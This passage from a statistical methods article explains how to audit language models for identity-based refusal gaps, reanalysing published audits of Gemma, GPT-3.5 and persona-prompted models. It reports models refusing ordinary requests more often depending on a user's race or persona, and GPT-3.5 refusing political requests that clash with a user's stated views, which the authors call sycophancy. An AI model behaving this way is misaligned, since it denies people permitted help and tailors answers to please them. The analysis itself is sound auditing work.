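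The small gap between the White and Singaporean biographies was uncertain from the published counts alone. In the regression, the Singaporean biography has an average effect of −1.8 points (p < 0.01), so the gap is probably real if the model is sound.

### Conditional logistic regression

An auditor can also estimate the odds ratio for a given prompt without assuming anything about how prompts are distributed. Take two conditions, A and B, and let β be the log of the odds ratio between them. Consider a prompt that the model refuses exactly once. Under the equation above, the probability of a refusal under A and an answer under B is proportional to e^(β + u), and the probability of the reverse is proportional to e^u, with the same denominator. Given that there was exactly one refusal, the probability that it came under A is

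e^(β + u) / (e^(β + u) + e^u) = e^β / (e^β + 1)

The prompt's own effect, u, has canceled out, and conditional logistic regression estimates β from these probabilities alone. Prompts with two refusals or none contribute nothing, since the number of refusals already determines both outcomes. Tennenbaum and Kapelner (2026), in *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software*, trace the idea to a 1934 study that compared siblings to isolate the effect of parental age on Down syndrome. They also propose a way to recover some information from the discarded pairs, but it relies on other variables that differ within a pair, so it doesn't help in a paired audit, where only the condition differs.

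If the model refuses b prompts only under A and c only under B, the estimated odds ratio is b/c. *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, a 1980 chapter by Breslow and Day for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, shows that McNemar's statistic is one of the standard tests of whether β is zero. The chapter also includes data on 63 women with endometrial cancer, each matched to a woman without it. In 29 pairs the women differed in estrogen use in one direction, and in 3 they differed in the other. The regression gave an odds ratio of 9.67, which is 29/3.

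In the invented audit of 1,000 prompts, with 14 discordant in one direction and 6 in the other, the odds ratio for a given prompt is 14/6, or 2.33. The odds ratio calculated from the overall refusal rates of 11.4% and 10.6% is only 1.09. The strength of the evidence is almost the same for both, since the standard errors that Sjölander and colleagues give for the log of each ratio lead to z = 1.74 for the first and 1.79 for the second. The 95% intervals, 0.90 to 6.07 and 0.99 to 1.19, both include 1. An auditor who reported only "2.33 times the odds" would make weak evidence of a small difference look like a large effect.

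Sjölander and colleagues also note that, with two conditions, the mixed-effects model gives the same estimate as the conditional one under mild assumptions. For Gemma, the number of prompts refused only with the Black biography (b) is 182 higher than the number refused only with the White one (c), and c is at most 79 under the limits worked out earlier. The ratio b/c is therefore at least 261/79, or 3.3. This is a useful check on the selected model, whose odds ratios for the four topics range from 4.5 to 10.9.

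If an auditor fits the conditional model to all six conditions at once, the prompts that Gemma always refused or always answered drop out, leaving only the mixed prompts. Haq and Saldías ran their two-proportion tests on this same subset. Unlike those tests, the conditional model accounts for how the prompts were selected, so it can properly use the subset.

Anything constant within a prompt, such as its topic, cancels along with u. This method therefore cannot show that Gemma refuses political prompts more often than gender ones, a difference the mixed-effects model estimates at 8.2 points when there is a biography. This method can still show whether the effect of a biography differs between topics.

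### The error from giving each prompt its own variable

An ordinary logistic regression with a dummy variable for each prompt estimates every u_j along with β. With two conditions, this gives the square of the correct odds ratio, so in the invented audit it would give 5.44 instead of 2.33.

IARC derives the result for matched patients, and the steps carry over directly. A discordant prompt has one refusal in two responses. The best-fitting u_j makes the two fitted probabilities add up to 1, to match that total. If the log-odds are u under B and u + β under A, this happens when u = −β/2, which puts the two conditions at −β/2 and +β/2. The fitted odds of refusal under A are then e^(β/2). But the model must also reproduce the observed split, in which b of the b + c refusals came under A, so these odds must equal b/c. Hence

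e^(β/2) = b/c, and e^β = (b/c)²

The dummy variable is fitted to a single refusal and absorbs half of the effect, so the regression doubles its estimate of β. In the conditional model, the odds that the one refusal came under A are e^β, so the estimate of e^β is b/c.

Collecting more responses per prompt reduces the bias, but adding prompts does not, because each new prompt adds a dummy variable that must be estimated from two responses. According to IARC, a true odds ratio of 2 is estimated at about 2.5 in sets of four (two patients and two controls) and is still about 4% too high in sets of twenty. In *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, Beck (2018) considers the dummy-variable method essentially unbiased from about 20 observations per group. An audit with six responses per prompt falls well short of that, so Haq and Saldías were right to use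 a random intercept.

### What the huge variance does to the model

A random intercept avoids this bias by assuming that prompt effects are normally distributed, but the data contain little information about whether they are. By the earlier reconstruction, Gemma answered 1,485 of the 2,201 prompts under all six conditions. Six answers out of six are about equally likely whether a prompt's log-odds of refusal are −10 or −30, because the probability of refusal is practically zero in both cases. The normality assumption therefore determines how extreme the estimated effects of these prompts are, and so largely determines the variance. The 97% figure is good evidence that prompts matter much more than identity cues, but it is not a precise measurement.

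Assuming the wrong distribution for the prompt effects may do little harm to the comparison between conditions. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) finds that estimates of condition effects are quite robust to this error, while estimates of the constant β0 and the shape of the distribution are not. In a paired audit, an auditor can also compare the result with that of the conditional model, which doesn't assume a distribution for the prompt effects.

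Errors in the calculation are another concern. To fit the model, software must average over all possible values of u_j for each prompt, and no exact formula exists for that average. The usual method, adaptive quadrature, evaluates it at a few well-chosen points. With one point, it is called the Laplace approximation, which is the default in the popular software package lme4. Stringer and Bilodeau (2022), in *Fitting Generalized Linear Mixed Models using Adaptive Quadrature*, recommend a minimum number of points for M groups with at least m observations each:

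k = (3/2) log_m(M) − 2, rounded up

For 2,186 texts with six responses each, this gives 5, so they would advise against the Laplace approximation. Haq and Saldías do not report which method they used.

The number of quadrature points can greatly affect the estimated variance. Stringer and Bilodeau refitted data on toenail infections in 294 patients, each seen two to seven times. The estimated intercept variance was 20.8 with one point, 13.6 with five and about 16 with eleven or more. The one slope they report hardly changed, from −0.400 to −0.391. That is mildly reassuring about the effect of the biographies, but Gemma's variance is about six times larger than in the toenail data, and *Exact Gradient Evaluation for Adaptive Quadrature Approximate Marginal Likelihood in Mixed Models* (2023) warns that the Laplace approximation, which uses one point, can fail dramatically in some models. Refitting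 the Gemma data with more points would take little computation and would settle whether the approximation distorts these estimates.

Even if calculated perfectly, the odds ratio would depend on a small number of prompts. The published counts are consistent with 40 prompts refused only with the White biography and 222 refused only with the Black one, a ratio of 5.6. They are equally consistent with 20 and 202, a ratio of 10.1. The second pair has 20 fewer prompts in each group, less than 1% of the total, but its odds ratio is almost twice as large, while the 8.3-point gap is the same. If no prompt had been refused only with the White biography, which the counts also allow, the ratio would be infinite. *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (Sterzinger and Kosmidis, 2022) describes infinite estimates as a familiar problem in these models and proposes a penalty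 that keeps the estimates finite.

### A linear model with clustered standard errors

A linear regression avoids most of these difficulties by modeling the probability itself:

P_ij = a_j + d_i

Here a_j is a separate constant for each prompt and d_i is the effect of the condition in percentage points. Separate constants do no harm in this model, because subtracting each prompt's average removes them exactly. With two conditions, the estimated effect is (b − c)/n, the raw difference in refusal rates. The auditor then clusters the standard errors by prompt, which allows responses to the same prompt to be related in any way and treats only different prompts as independent. The standard error is

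sqrt( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

In the invented audit, this gives a gap of 0.8 points and z = 1.79, the same as McNemar's test to two decimal places. For Gemma's two biographies, the limits on the number of discordant prompts mean the standard error is between 0.59 and 0.82 points. Even the larger standard error gives a 95% interval of about 6.7 to 9.9 points. By contrast, the selected model's interval for the odds ratio on gender prompts runs from 4 to 16.

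The linear model is wrong about individual prompts. It assumes that a biography adds the same number of percentage points to every prompt's refusal probability, and it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Neither fault distorts the average effect when every prompt appears under every condition.

Beck points out that the linear model counts groups whose outcome never varies as zeros in its average, while the logistic model drops them. In one political dataset, the linear model estimated that democracy raised the chance that a country's leader had a graduate degree by 26.0 percentage points across all countries, and by 29.5 points when countries that never had such a leader were excluded. The logistic model's estimate was 29.7 points. Beck urges researchers to report both linear estimates, since the choice between them depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The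 case for including every group is stronger in an audit of refusals, because an average over the requests the auditor chose should include prompts on which identity made no observed difference.

An auditor can also cluster standard errors by *BOLD*'s subcategories to allow for related prompts. If this tripled the larger standard error, as in Miller's most extreme example, the interval for the two biographies would run from about 3.5 to 13 points.

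## The GPT-3.5 persona audit and the wording of identity

The 95% interval for Gemma's two biographies reflects variation across prompts but not across biographies, because Haq and Saldías wrote only one sentence for each group. Another sentence about a Black man might have produced a different gap. An older audit of GPT-3.5 used five biographies per group, which gives some idea of how much the wording matters.

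### Biographies and requests

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with a biography of about five sentences, followed by a request the model might refuse. GPT-3.5 also wrote the biographies, five at a time, when asked for people of a given type. The types were 11 demographic and political groups and fans of each of the 32 National Football League teams, for a total of 215 biographies.

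The audit used 105 requests. Of these, 45 were for information that OpenAI's rules restricted, such as how to make a fake online account look legitimate. Another 30 were for left-leaning political proposals or arguments, and 30 were for right-leaning ones. GPT-4o, a stronger model, classified each response by whether it answered the request, so a polite change of subject counted as a refusal.

The largest differences were political.

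| | Conservative biographies | Liberal biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning requests refused | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning requests refused | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse a political request when it clashed with the user's declared views. Li, Chen and Saphra call this sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They ran the audit in June 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 many times, so the rates are now of historical interest.

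Without a biography, GPT-3.5 gave more stock refusals such as "I'm sorry", but not more refusals overall. After a biography, it tended to redirect users gently. Li, Chen and Saphra suspect that the biography made GPT-3.5 more conversational, as suggested earlier for Gemma.

### Screening requests in advance

Li, Chen and Saphra kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some but not all of 22 trial personas. Haq and Saldías similarly selected mixed prompts, but after their main experiment rather than before it.

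The validity of the usual tests can depend on when the auditor selects requests. Suppose a model refuses a certain request half the time, whoever sends it, and an auditor compares two conditions. If the auditor keeps the request only when the final responses differ, the data will always contain one refusal and one answer. This produces the negative covariance that can make an unpaired test misleading. If the auditor instead keeps the request because of trial responses and then collects new ones, the new pair can still be two refusals, two answers or one of each, with the same probabilities as before, so the usual tests on the new responses remain valid.

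Screening changes which requests the refusal rates describe. With 22 trials, a request that the model refuses half the time for everyone is almost certain to pass, while one that it refuses 1% of the time has only a 20% chance of passing. The requests that pass are therefore mostly borderline ones, where a biography can more easily change the outcome. The 32-point gap on right-leaning requests is probably much larger than the gap on an ordinary user's political questions. A request can also pass through replicate noise alone, so passing the screen is not evidence that identity matters.

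Reusing the trial responses in the final data would weaken the protection from screening. Li, Chen and Saphra do not say whether they reused them. In their results table, refusals are out of 50 for each group, or ten responses per biography. With 215 biographies and 105 requests, that makes 225,750 responses, which matches their stated total without any extra trial responses, but the trial responses could still be among the ten. The effect would be small, because one trial response for each of 22 personas and 105 requests is 2,310 responses, or 4% of the 57,750 for the demographic and political groups.

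### The analysis of variance

To test for differences between groups, Li, Chen and Saphra used a two-way analysis of variance, which divides the variation in refusals into parts due to identity, the question, the interaction between them, and a remainder. The interaction measures how much the gap between groups changes from one question to another. For example, when asked for a policy to arm all teachers, GPT-3.5 refused 37 of 50 times with liberal biographies and never with conservative ones, a gap of 74 points. When asked for a plan to defund and ban abortion providers, it refused 47 times with liberal biographies and 34 times with conservative ones, a gap of 26 points.

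The p-values for identity and for its interaction with the question were as follows.

| | Censored information | Left-leaning requests | Right-leaning requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.18 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Politics × question | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Age | < 0.01 | 0.27 | < 0.01 |
| Age × question | 0.03 | 0.25 | < 0.01 |
| Race | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Race × question | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0.02 |
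| Gender | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gender × question | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

GPT-3.5 treated liberals and conservatives differently on some requests for censored information, but the differences largely canceled out on average. Li, Chen and Saphra say that political allegiance does not affect these refusals. The average difference is not significant, but the interaction between allegiance and request is highly significant. The gender gap, by contrast, is small, with no sign that it varies between requests.

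Each test divides the variation due to identity by the leftover variation, called the error term, and the choice of error term determines what the result can show. The paper does not print the error term's degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information behind it), but the other figures reveal them. If the data are refusal counts out of ten for each biography and request, the sum of squares for a comparison of two equal groups is

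sum of squares = (number of counts / 4) × gap²

For politics on right-leaning requests, there are 300 counts and the sum of squares is 774.4, which gives a gap of 3.2 refusals out of ten. This matches the published rates of 76% and 44%. For gender on censored information, there are 450 counts (two groups, five biographies each, 45 requests) and the sum of squares is 12.8, so GPT-3.5 refused women about 3.4 percentage points more often than men.

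The 450 counts fall into 90 combinations of gender and request, which leaves 450 − 90 = 360 degrees of freedom for the error term. With 360 degrees of freedom, the reported F statistic of 5.5 gives the published p value of 0.02. The test therefore treats each count as if it came from a different person sending one request, but the audit had only ten biographies.

### Two sets of biographies for the same group

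Li, Chen and Saphra checked whether biographies produced by the same instruction were interchangeable. They compared two sets of Black biographies with each other and did the same for two sets of White biographies. Sets for the same group differed significantly on requests for censored information, but not on political requests.

This undermines the gender result, which concerns the same 45 requests. If two sets of biographies for the same group can differ significantly, a significant difference between biographies of women and men may be unrelated to gender. The paper does not give the size of the same-group differences. But if those comparisons used as many biographies, requests and responses as the gender comparison, a difference would have needed to be about three points to reach significance, which is nearly as large as the gender gap of 3.4 points.

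The biographies also differ in ways that could affect refusals. One woman is an environmental scientist who mentors young women, while one man is a software engineer who hikes, bakes bread and owns a dog. Li, Chen and Saphra point out that the women's biographies mention gender explicitly and the men's do not, and that the Asian-American and Hispanic biographies always name a country of origin.

The political result is much harder to attribute to accidents of wording. The same biographies were used for both rows of the table of political refusals. A biography that simply made GPT-3.5 more cautious would have raised both refusal rates, but the liberal biographies raised one and lowered the other. Li, Chen and Saphra still go too far when they conclude from their check that only identity affects refusals of political requests, because two nonsignificant comparisons cannot establish that wording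 never matters.

Even so, the cue included political positions as well as a label. One conservative biography declares a belief in "defending the rights of the unborn", and some of the requests were about abortion. GPT-3.5 may have responded to positions like this one as well as to the word "conservative".

### Why more responses do not replace more biographies

To test whether GPT-3.5 treats women and men differently in general, and not just these ten people, an auditor can average each biography's refusal rate over all 45 requests and the ten responses to each. An ordinary t-test then compares the five averages for women with the five for men. Each group contributes 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, so the test has 8. Collecting a thousand responses per request would make the averages more precise but would not add degrees of freedom.

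The same point follows from the variance of the gap between two groups. With k biographies per group, q requests and r responses to each, it is

variance = 2 × ( B²/k + I²/(kq) + R²/(kqr) )

Here B is the standard deviation of the biographies' average refusal rates within a group, I measures how much a biography's effect varies between requests, and R measures replicate noise. More requests reduce the second and third terms, more responses reduce only the third, and only more biographies reduce the first. If B is 5 percentage points and k is 5, the standard error of the gap is at least 3.2 points, however many responses the auditor collects.

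The evidence for a gender gap on censored information is marginal even in the best plausible case. If GPT-3.5 did not consistently refuse some biographies more often than others of the same gender, the F statistic would be expected to stay near 5.5, which with 8 degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.047. Any consistent differences would weaken the result. For each of the main comparisons, we can calculate how large B would have to be for the gap to lose significance at the 5% level.

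| Comparison | Gap (points) | B at which significance is lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative, right-leaning requests | 32 | 22 |
| Liberal and conservative, left-leaning requests | 28 | 19 |
| Asian-American and White, censored information | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| Women and men, censored information | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Li, Chen and Saphra chart the spread between biographies but do not give the values. A spread of 2.3 points would be unremarkable for five different life stories, while 22 points would be very large. The gap between the Asian-American and White biographies falls between these two figures.

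Eight degrees of freedom may be too many. GPT-3.5 wrote all five biographies for a group in a single message, so the biographies are not independent, as Li, Chen and Saphra acknowledge. They also discarded some sets by hand, including a White set in which users took pride in their "White American heritage". If the biographies in a set share a style or theme, the unit of analysis should be the set. The main comparison has only one set per group, which is too few to estimate the variation between sets.

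The football result has the same weakness. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers had the highest refusal rate in all three categories of request, and GPT-3.5 refused them 5 to 10 points more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans. All three results came from the same five Chargers biographies, so their agreement is not independent replication. Something in those biographies other than the team could have raised the refusal rate each time.

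The choice of error term matters less for the interaction tests. Their proper error term is the variation in how each biography's effect changes between requests, and this variation makes up nearly all of the error term that Li, Chen and Saphra used. For gender on censored information, it has 352 degrees of freedom.

They state that their claims "apply to a particular set of personas". Within that set, the gender gap is a real difference between five biographies of women and five of men. To support a broader claim, they could have sent each request once with 50 biographies per group instead of ten times with five. This would have reduced the part of the standard error due to B by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, without changing the number of requests. The 50 biographies would have had to come from separate messages.

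### The argument from psychology

Psychologists have debated this problem for more than fifty years. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticized researchers who tested a small number of words and drew conclusions about language in general. Suppose people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing more readers gives a better estimate of the difference between those two lists, but it doesn't show whether people would read another 20 nouns faster than another 20 verbs. To answer that broader question, the analysis must treat the words as a random sample, as it already treats the readers, rather than as fixed.

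Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* reports simulations in which tests that allowed for only one of the two sources of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended number of false positives.

*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) extended the argument to experiments that use photographs of particular Black and White people to represent whole groups. Its solution is a mixed-effects model with random effects for participants and photographs. In an audit of refusals, requests correspond to participants and biographies to photographs, so the statistical model would need a random effect for each biography as well as the one for each prompt that Haq and Saldías included.

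There are reasons not to apply the rule mechanically. Forster and Dickinson found that the corrected tests are very conservative when the words differ little. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objected that researchers often applied Clark's correction unnecessarily, because careful matching of the words had already removed most of the variation between lists. This objection is weak for the GPT-3.5 audit, where nobody matched the women's life stories with the men's, but stronger for the Gemma audit, where the two biographies differ by a single word.

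How much wording matters compared with repeated runs also depends on what the researcher measures. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the instruction and 100 runs of each. The version accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and repeated runs for 11%, but for the number of ideas the figures were 4% and 34%. An auditor cannot assume that either is negligible without measuring both.

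### Whether different cues for one group agree

The biographies in the GPT-3.5 audit are all cues of one kind. A name, a dialect or an earlier conversation can also signal a user's identity to a model, and auditors often choose one kind of cue to represent a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the choice matters. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. In the prompts, users asked whether to see a doctor, whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law, or what salary to request. The study measured advice, so its numbers may not carry over to refusals, but audits of refusals lack this kind of comparison between cues.

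Tonneau and colleagues signaled race in four ways: first names from three published lists, a translation of the prompt into African American English, earlier conversations from two datasets, and a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". For each prompt, they calculated how far each cue moved the model's average answer from its answer without a cue. They then measured how these shifts correlated across prompts.

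| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

As the last row shows, the same kind of cue for two different groups produced more similar shifts, on average, than different kinds of cue for the same group, which had an average correlation of 0.66. Much of a cue's effect on a model's answers therefore has little to do with the group it signals. The correlation of 0.99 between name lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every name appeared in the same note about the user, and the note itself may have caused most of the shift.

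For an audit, the direction of the gap between groups matters more than these correlations. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender gaps in eight of the nine. The exception for race was Llama-3.1's legal advice, where the cues agreed on the direction of the gap and differed only in its size.

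They also report that a study with a single cue would find a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. If seven cues each pointed in a random direction, about 34% of them would differ from the majority. The figure for race is close to that, but many of the gaps, especially those for names and conversations, were near zero, where a change of direction means little. With so many prompts, even tiny gaps on opposite sides of zero can have intervals that do not overlap. The results therefore give more reason to distrust the direction of a small gap found with one cue than that of a large one.

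Cues also differ in how clearly they convey race and in what else they convey. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99.3% of the users described as Black, but only 9.7% of those who wrote in African American English and between 8.6% and 35.6% of those with names common among Black Americans. OLMo2 never guessed that a user of African American English was Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than the other models' advice. A model can therefore respond to how a sentence is written without identifying the writer's group. The kind of cue also explained 45% of the variation in the prompts' reading level, and reading level predicted the advice in all nine combinations.

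### Cue differences and run-to-run variation

Random variation between runs could explain some of the disagreement between cues. Tonneau and colleagues checked this for GPT-5.2 by repeating 150 prompts per task five times under each of eight conditions, one of which had no cue.

| Task | Average answer across the eight conditions | Largest standard deviation over five runs | Ratio of range to standard deviation |
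|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, share of "yes" | 72.1% to 92.3% | 1.3 points | 16 |
| Legal, share of "yes" | 27.0% to 38.3% | 2.1 points | 5 |
| Salary | $81,700 to $93,600 | $676 | 18 |

They conclude that the spread between cues is 5 to 18 times as large as the variation between runs. This ratio somewhat overstates the cues' effect, because it divides a range by a standard deviation. Eight averages that differed only by chance would typically span about 2.8 standard deviations. The healthcare and salary ranges are still far wider than that, while the legal range is about twice what chance alone would produce.

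Differences between prompts may also confound the comparison. Tonneau and colleagues do not say whether all eight conditions used the same 150 base prompts. If each condition had its own selection, prompt differences alone could produce a range of about 11 points in the legal task, as wide as the one observed. The healthcare range of 20 points would still be hard to explain this way.

Different cues to the same identity sometimes have effects in the same direction. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, changed the apparent gender of applicants for jobs, loans and university places by swapping pronouns, changing first names or adding words such as "male". They tested each change with McNemar's test. All 22 significant gender effects that the models left unmentioned in their reasoning favored women, but the effects varied in size. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the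 hiring task, four versions of the gender change gave effects between 2.8 and 5.1 points. Most of these changes altered only a word or two in an otherwise identical application, so their effects were less likely to differ than those of a dialect and a biography.

### Audits with one biography per group

An audit with one biography per group has no degrees of freedom for estimating how much results vary between wordings. Wells and Windschitl (1999) call the use of several examples of a category "stimulus sampling" and argue that researchers need it whenever the examples might differ. They say the averages and error estimates from three experiments that lacked it have no real value.

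That verdict would be too harsh for the Gemma audit. Its Black and White biographies differ by one word, so the effects of their shared wording cancel. The effect of that word may still depend on the rest of the sentence, however. The 2,201 prompts give a precise estimate of the gap for the sales executive, but they cannot show whether it would be the same for a nurse.

An auditor could find out by writing several templates and filling each one with both identities. Suppose five templates gave gaps of 12, 9, 8, 5 and 2 percentage points. The average is 7.2 points, with a standard deviation of 3.8 and a standard error of 3.8 / √5, or 1.7. Each template provides one gap, so the test has 4 degrees of freedom and the 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 12.0 points. Gemma's single pair of biographies gave a much narrower interval of 6.7 to 9.9, but the wider interval applies to other sentences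 of the same kind.

It would still not apply to names or dialects. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several kinds of cue and reporting each result and the range instead of a single pooled figure. Pooling would be especially misleading if an explicit statement of race increased refusals and a dialect reduced them, because the two effects could nearly cancel out in the average.

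## Two audits that compared many personas at once

Using several cues for each group makes a result less likely to depend on the wording of one cue, but it multiplies the comparisons the auditor must make. Two studies of personas handled these comparisons differently. One sent every prompt with every persona, and the other drew combinations at random.

The first study told the model to take on a role, and the second asked it how a certain kind of person would label a text. Neither varied who the user was. A refusal may be a response to the role-play or to the request to guess a group's opinions, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a model treats users.

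### 162 personas and 30 paraphrases of an assistant

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemma-7B. They first released the study in 2024, and the models are now several generations old. Each model answered questions about common misconceptions, academic subjects and social stereotypes, completed a set of attitude questionnaires, and rated 626 tweets, once for offensiveness and once for racism.

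Luz de Araujo and Roth opened each prompt with "You are a" and one of 162 personas in 12 categories, such as race, sexuality, ideology, profession and political figures. For comparison, they also ran the prompts with no persona and with 30 control personas: "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases, such as "supportive aide" and "dependable underling". Each model received the same items under every persona, and the study produced about 90 million responses. They searched the responses for phrases typical of refusals, but counted a match as a refusal only if they could not extract an answer.

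On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% as the Austrian politician Jörg Haider, although the reason it gave, that it could not respond as a real person, applied equally to both. Among the race personas, "Black person" had the highest refusal rate in five of the seven models. Its average across all seven was 9.02%, compared with 4.31% for "white person", the next highest.

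### Cochran's Q

To test whether refusals differed between personas, Luz de Araujo and Roth used Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. The null hypothesis is that the persona makes no difference. Under this hypothesis, if a model refuses a prompt for two of three personas, for example, those two are equally likely to be any of the three possible pairs.

Let k be the number of personas, C the number of refusals for one persona, R the number of refusals for one prompt, and N the total number of refusals. Then

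Q = (k − 1) × (k ΣC² − N²) / (kN − ΣR²)

The first sum runs over personas and the second over prompts. With enough mixed prompts, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis.

Suppose an auditor compares personas A, B and C and finds ten prompts with at least one refusal.

| Refused for | Prompts | Refusals for A | Refusals for B | Refusals for C |
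|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Here N is 16, and ΣC² is 81 + 25 + 4, or 110. Six prompts have one refusal, two have two and two have three, so ΣR² is 6 + 8 + 18, or 32. This gives

Q = 2 × (330 − 256) / (48 − 32) = 148 / 16 = 9.25

With 2 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.01, but this approximation is rough for so few prompts. The eight mixed prompts have 3⁸, or 6,561, equally likely arrangements, and 48 of them give a Q of at least 9.25, so the exact p is 0.007.

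The two prompts that the model refuses for all three personas do not affect the result. Without them the totals are 7, 3 and 0, and Q is 2 × (174 − 100) / (30 − 14), which is again 9.25. Prompts that the model answers for all three personas add nothing to any of the sums.

With two personas, let b be the number of prompts refused only for the first and c the number refused only for the second. The formula then reduces to

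Q = (b − c)² / (b + c)

which is the square of McNemar's z.

### What a significant Q leaves open

Q was significant at p < 0.001 for every model and task except the racism ratings of one model, Zephyr (p = 0.49). With 162 personas, this is a weak finding. If a model refused only three prompts, each for Adolf Hitler and nobody else, the exact p-value would be (1/162)², or about 0.00004. The test would correctly reject the hypothesis that the model treats all personas alike, but the result would not be evidence of an effect of race or gender.

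Even a set of paraphrases can produce significant differences in such a test. Luz de Araujo and Roth analyzed the attitude scores, which are ratings and not yes-or-no outcomes, with Friedman's test, the counterpart of Cochran's Q for ranked data. Scores differed significantly across the 162 personas in 44 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, and across the control personas, which all describe a helpful assistant, in 35 of 49.

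Q also assumes that, if personas make no difference, every pair of personas is equally likely to share a refusal. Near-synonyms such as "gay person" and "homosexual person" can violate this assumption. As an extreme case, suppose four personas form two pairs of synonyms, and the model always treats synonyms alike. Suppose also that each prompt refused for some personas but not others is equally likely to be refused for either pair. The four refusal rates are then equal in the long run, but with many prompts Q is significant at the 5% level about 11% of the time.

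To find out which personas differ, the auditor can follow Q with McNemar's test on each pair. In the example with three personas, the exact version gives these results.

| Pair | Split of discordant prompts | p | p × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| A and C | 7 to 0 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| B and C | 3 to 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last column shows the p-values after the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each one by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false positive among them to at most 5%. Only the difference between A and C remains significant, and only narrowly. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next smallest by 2 and the largest by 1, and stops at the first that is not significant.

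Comparing every pair of 162 personas takes 13,041 tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 0.05 to about 0.000004. To be significant at that threshold, a pair would need at least 19 discordant prompts, all in the same direction, whereas a single planned comparison needs only six. If the auditor decides in advance to compare only the seven race personas with one another, there are 21 pairs and ten such prompts are enough. Luz de Araujo and Roth do not report pairwise tests of refusals, so their Q tests cannot establish that the gap between "black person" and "white person" is significant in any particular model.

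*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), a study of responses to news headlines, compares personas in pairs using Pearson's chi-squared test with a Bonferroni correction. The test treats responses to the same headline as independent, a problem the correction does not fix, and the study calls these results exploratory. The comparisons between personas use identical headlines, but the responses without a persona came from 1,000 headlines per condition and those with personas from only 300. Differences between the headlines could therefore contribute to the gap between responses with and without a persona.

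### Control personas as a yardstick

The control personas are more useful than Q, because Q cannot separate an effect of identity from ordinary sensitivity to wording. For each model, Luz de Araujo and Roth divided the standard deviation of the refusal rates within each category of persona by the standard deviation among the 30 controls. They called refusals disparate in any category where this ratio was above 1.

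The number of disparate categories ranged from four in GPT-4 to all twelve in Mistral-7B. Ideologies, political figures and specific professions exceeded the controls in all seven models. Race exceeded them in every model except GPT-3.5, and sexuality in every model except GPT-4. Luz de Araujo and Roth consider some of this variation desirable, such as the higher refusal rates for a fascist persona and for Hitler, but see the differences by race and sexuality as potentially unfair.

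A ratio above 1 is weak evidence because chance often produces one. With only seven race personas, the ratio would exceed 1 about 44% of the time even if their refusal rates varied exactly as much as those of the controls and both followed a normal distribution. It would have to be about 1.6 to be significant at the 5% level. Across twelve categories, chance alone would put about five above 1, so GPT-4's total of four is unremarkable, even though its refusals plainly differed between political figures. The result for race is stronger because it recurs across models. If the seven models were independent, six or more would exceed the controls by chance only about 3% of the time.

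Another limit of the controls is that they measure only how much refusals change when an auditor rephrases "helpful assistant". Rephrasing an identity may matter more. Gemma-7B refused 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% of the time as an "african american person". Luz de Araujo and Roth treat this as evidence that refusals are arbitrary. The gap between "black person" and "white person" may therefore also depend heavily on the label chosen.

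A better comparison would include several phrasings of each identity and some personas with irrelevant attributes, such as "a person who owns a blue bicycle". If the model refused as often with the bicycle owner as with the demographic personas, the instruction to adopt a persona, rather than the demographic group, would probably be causing the refusals.
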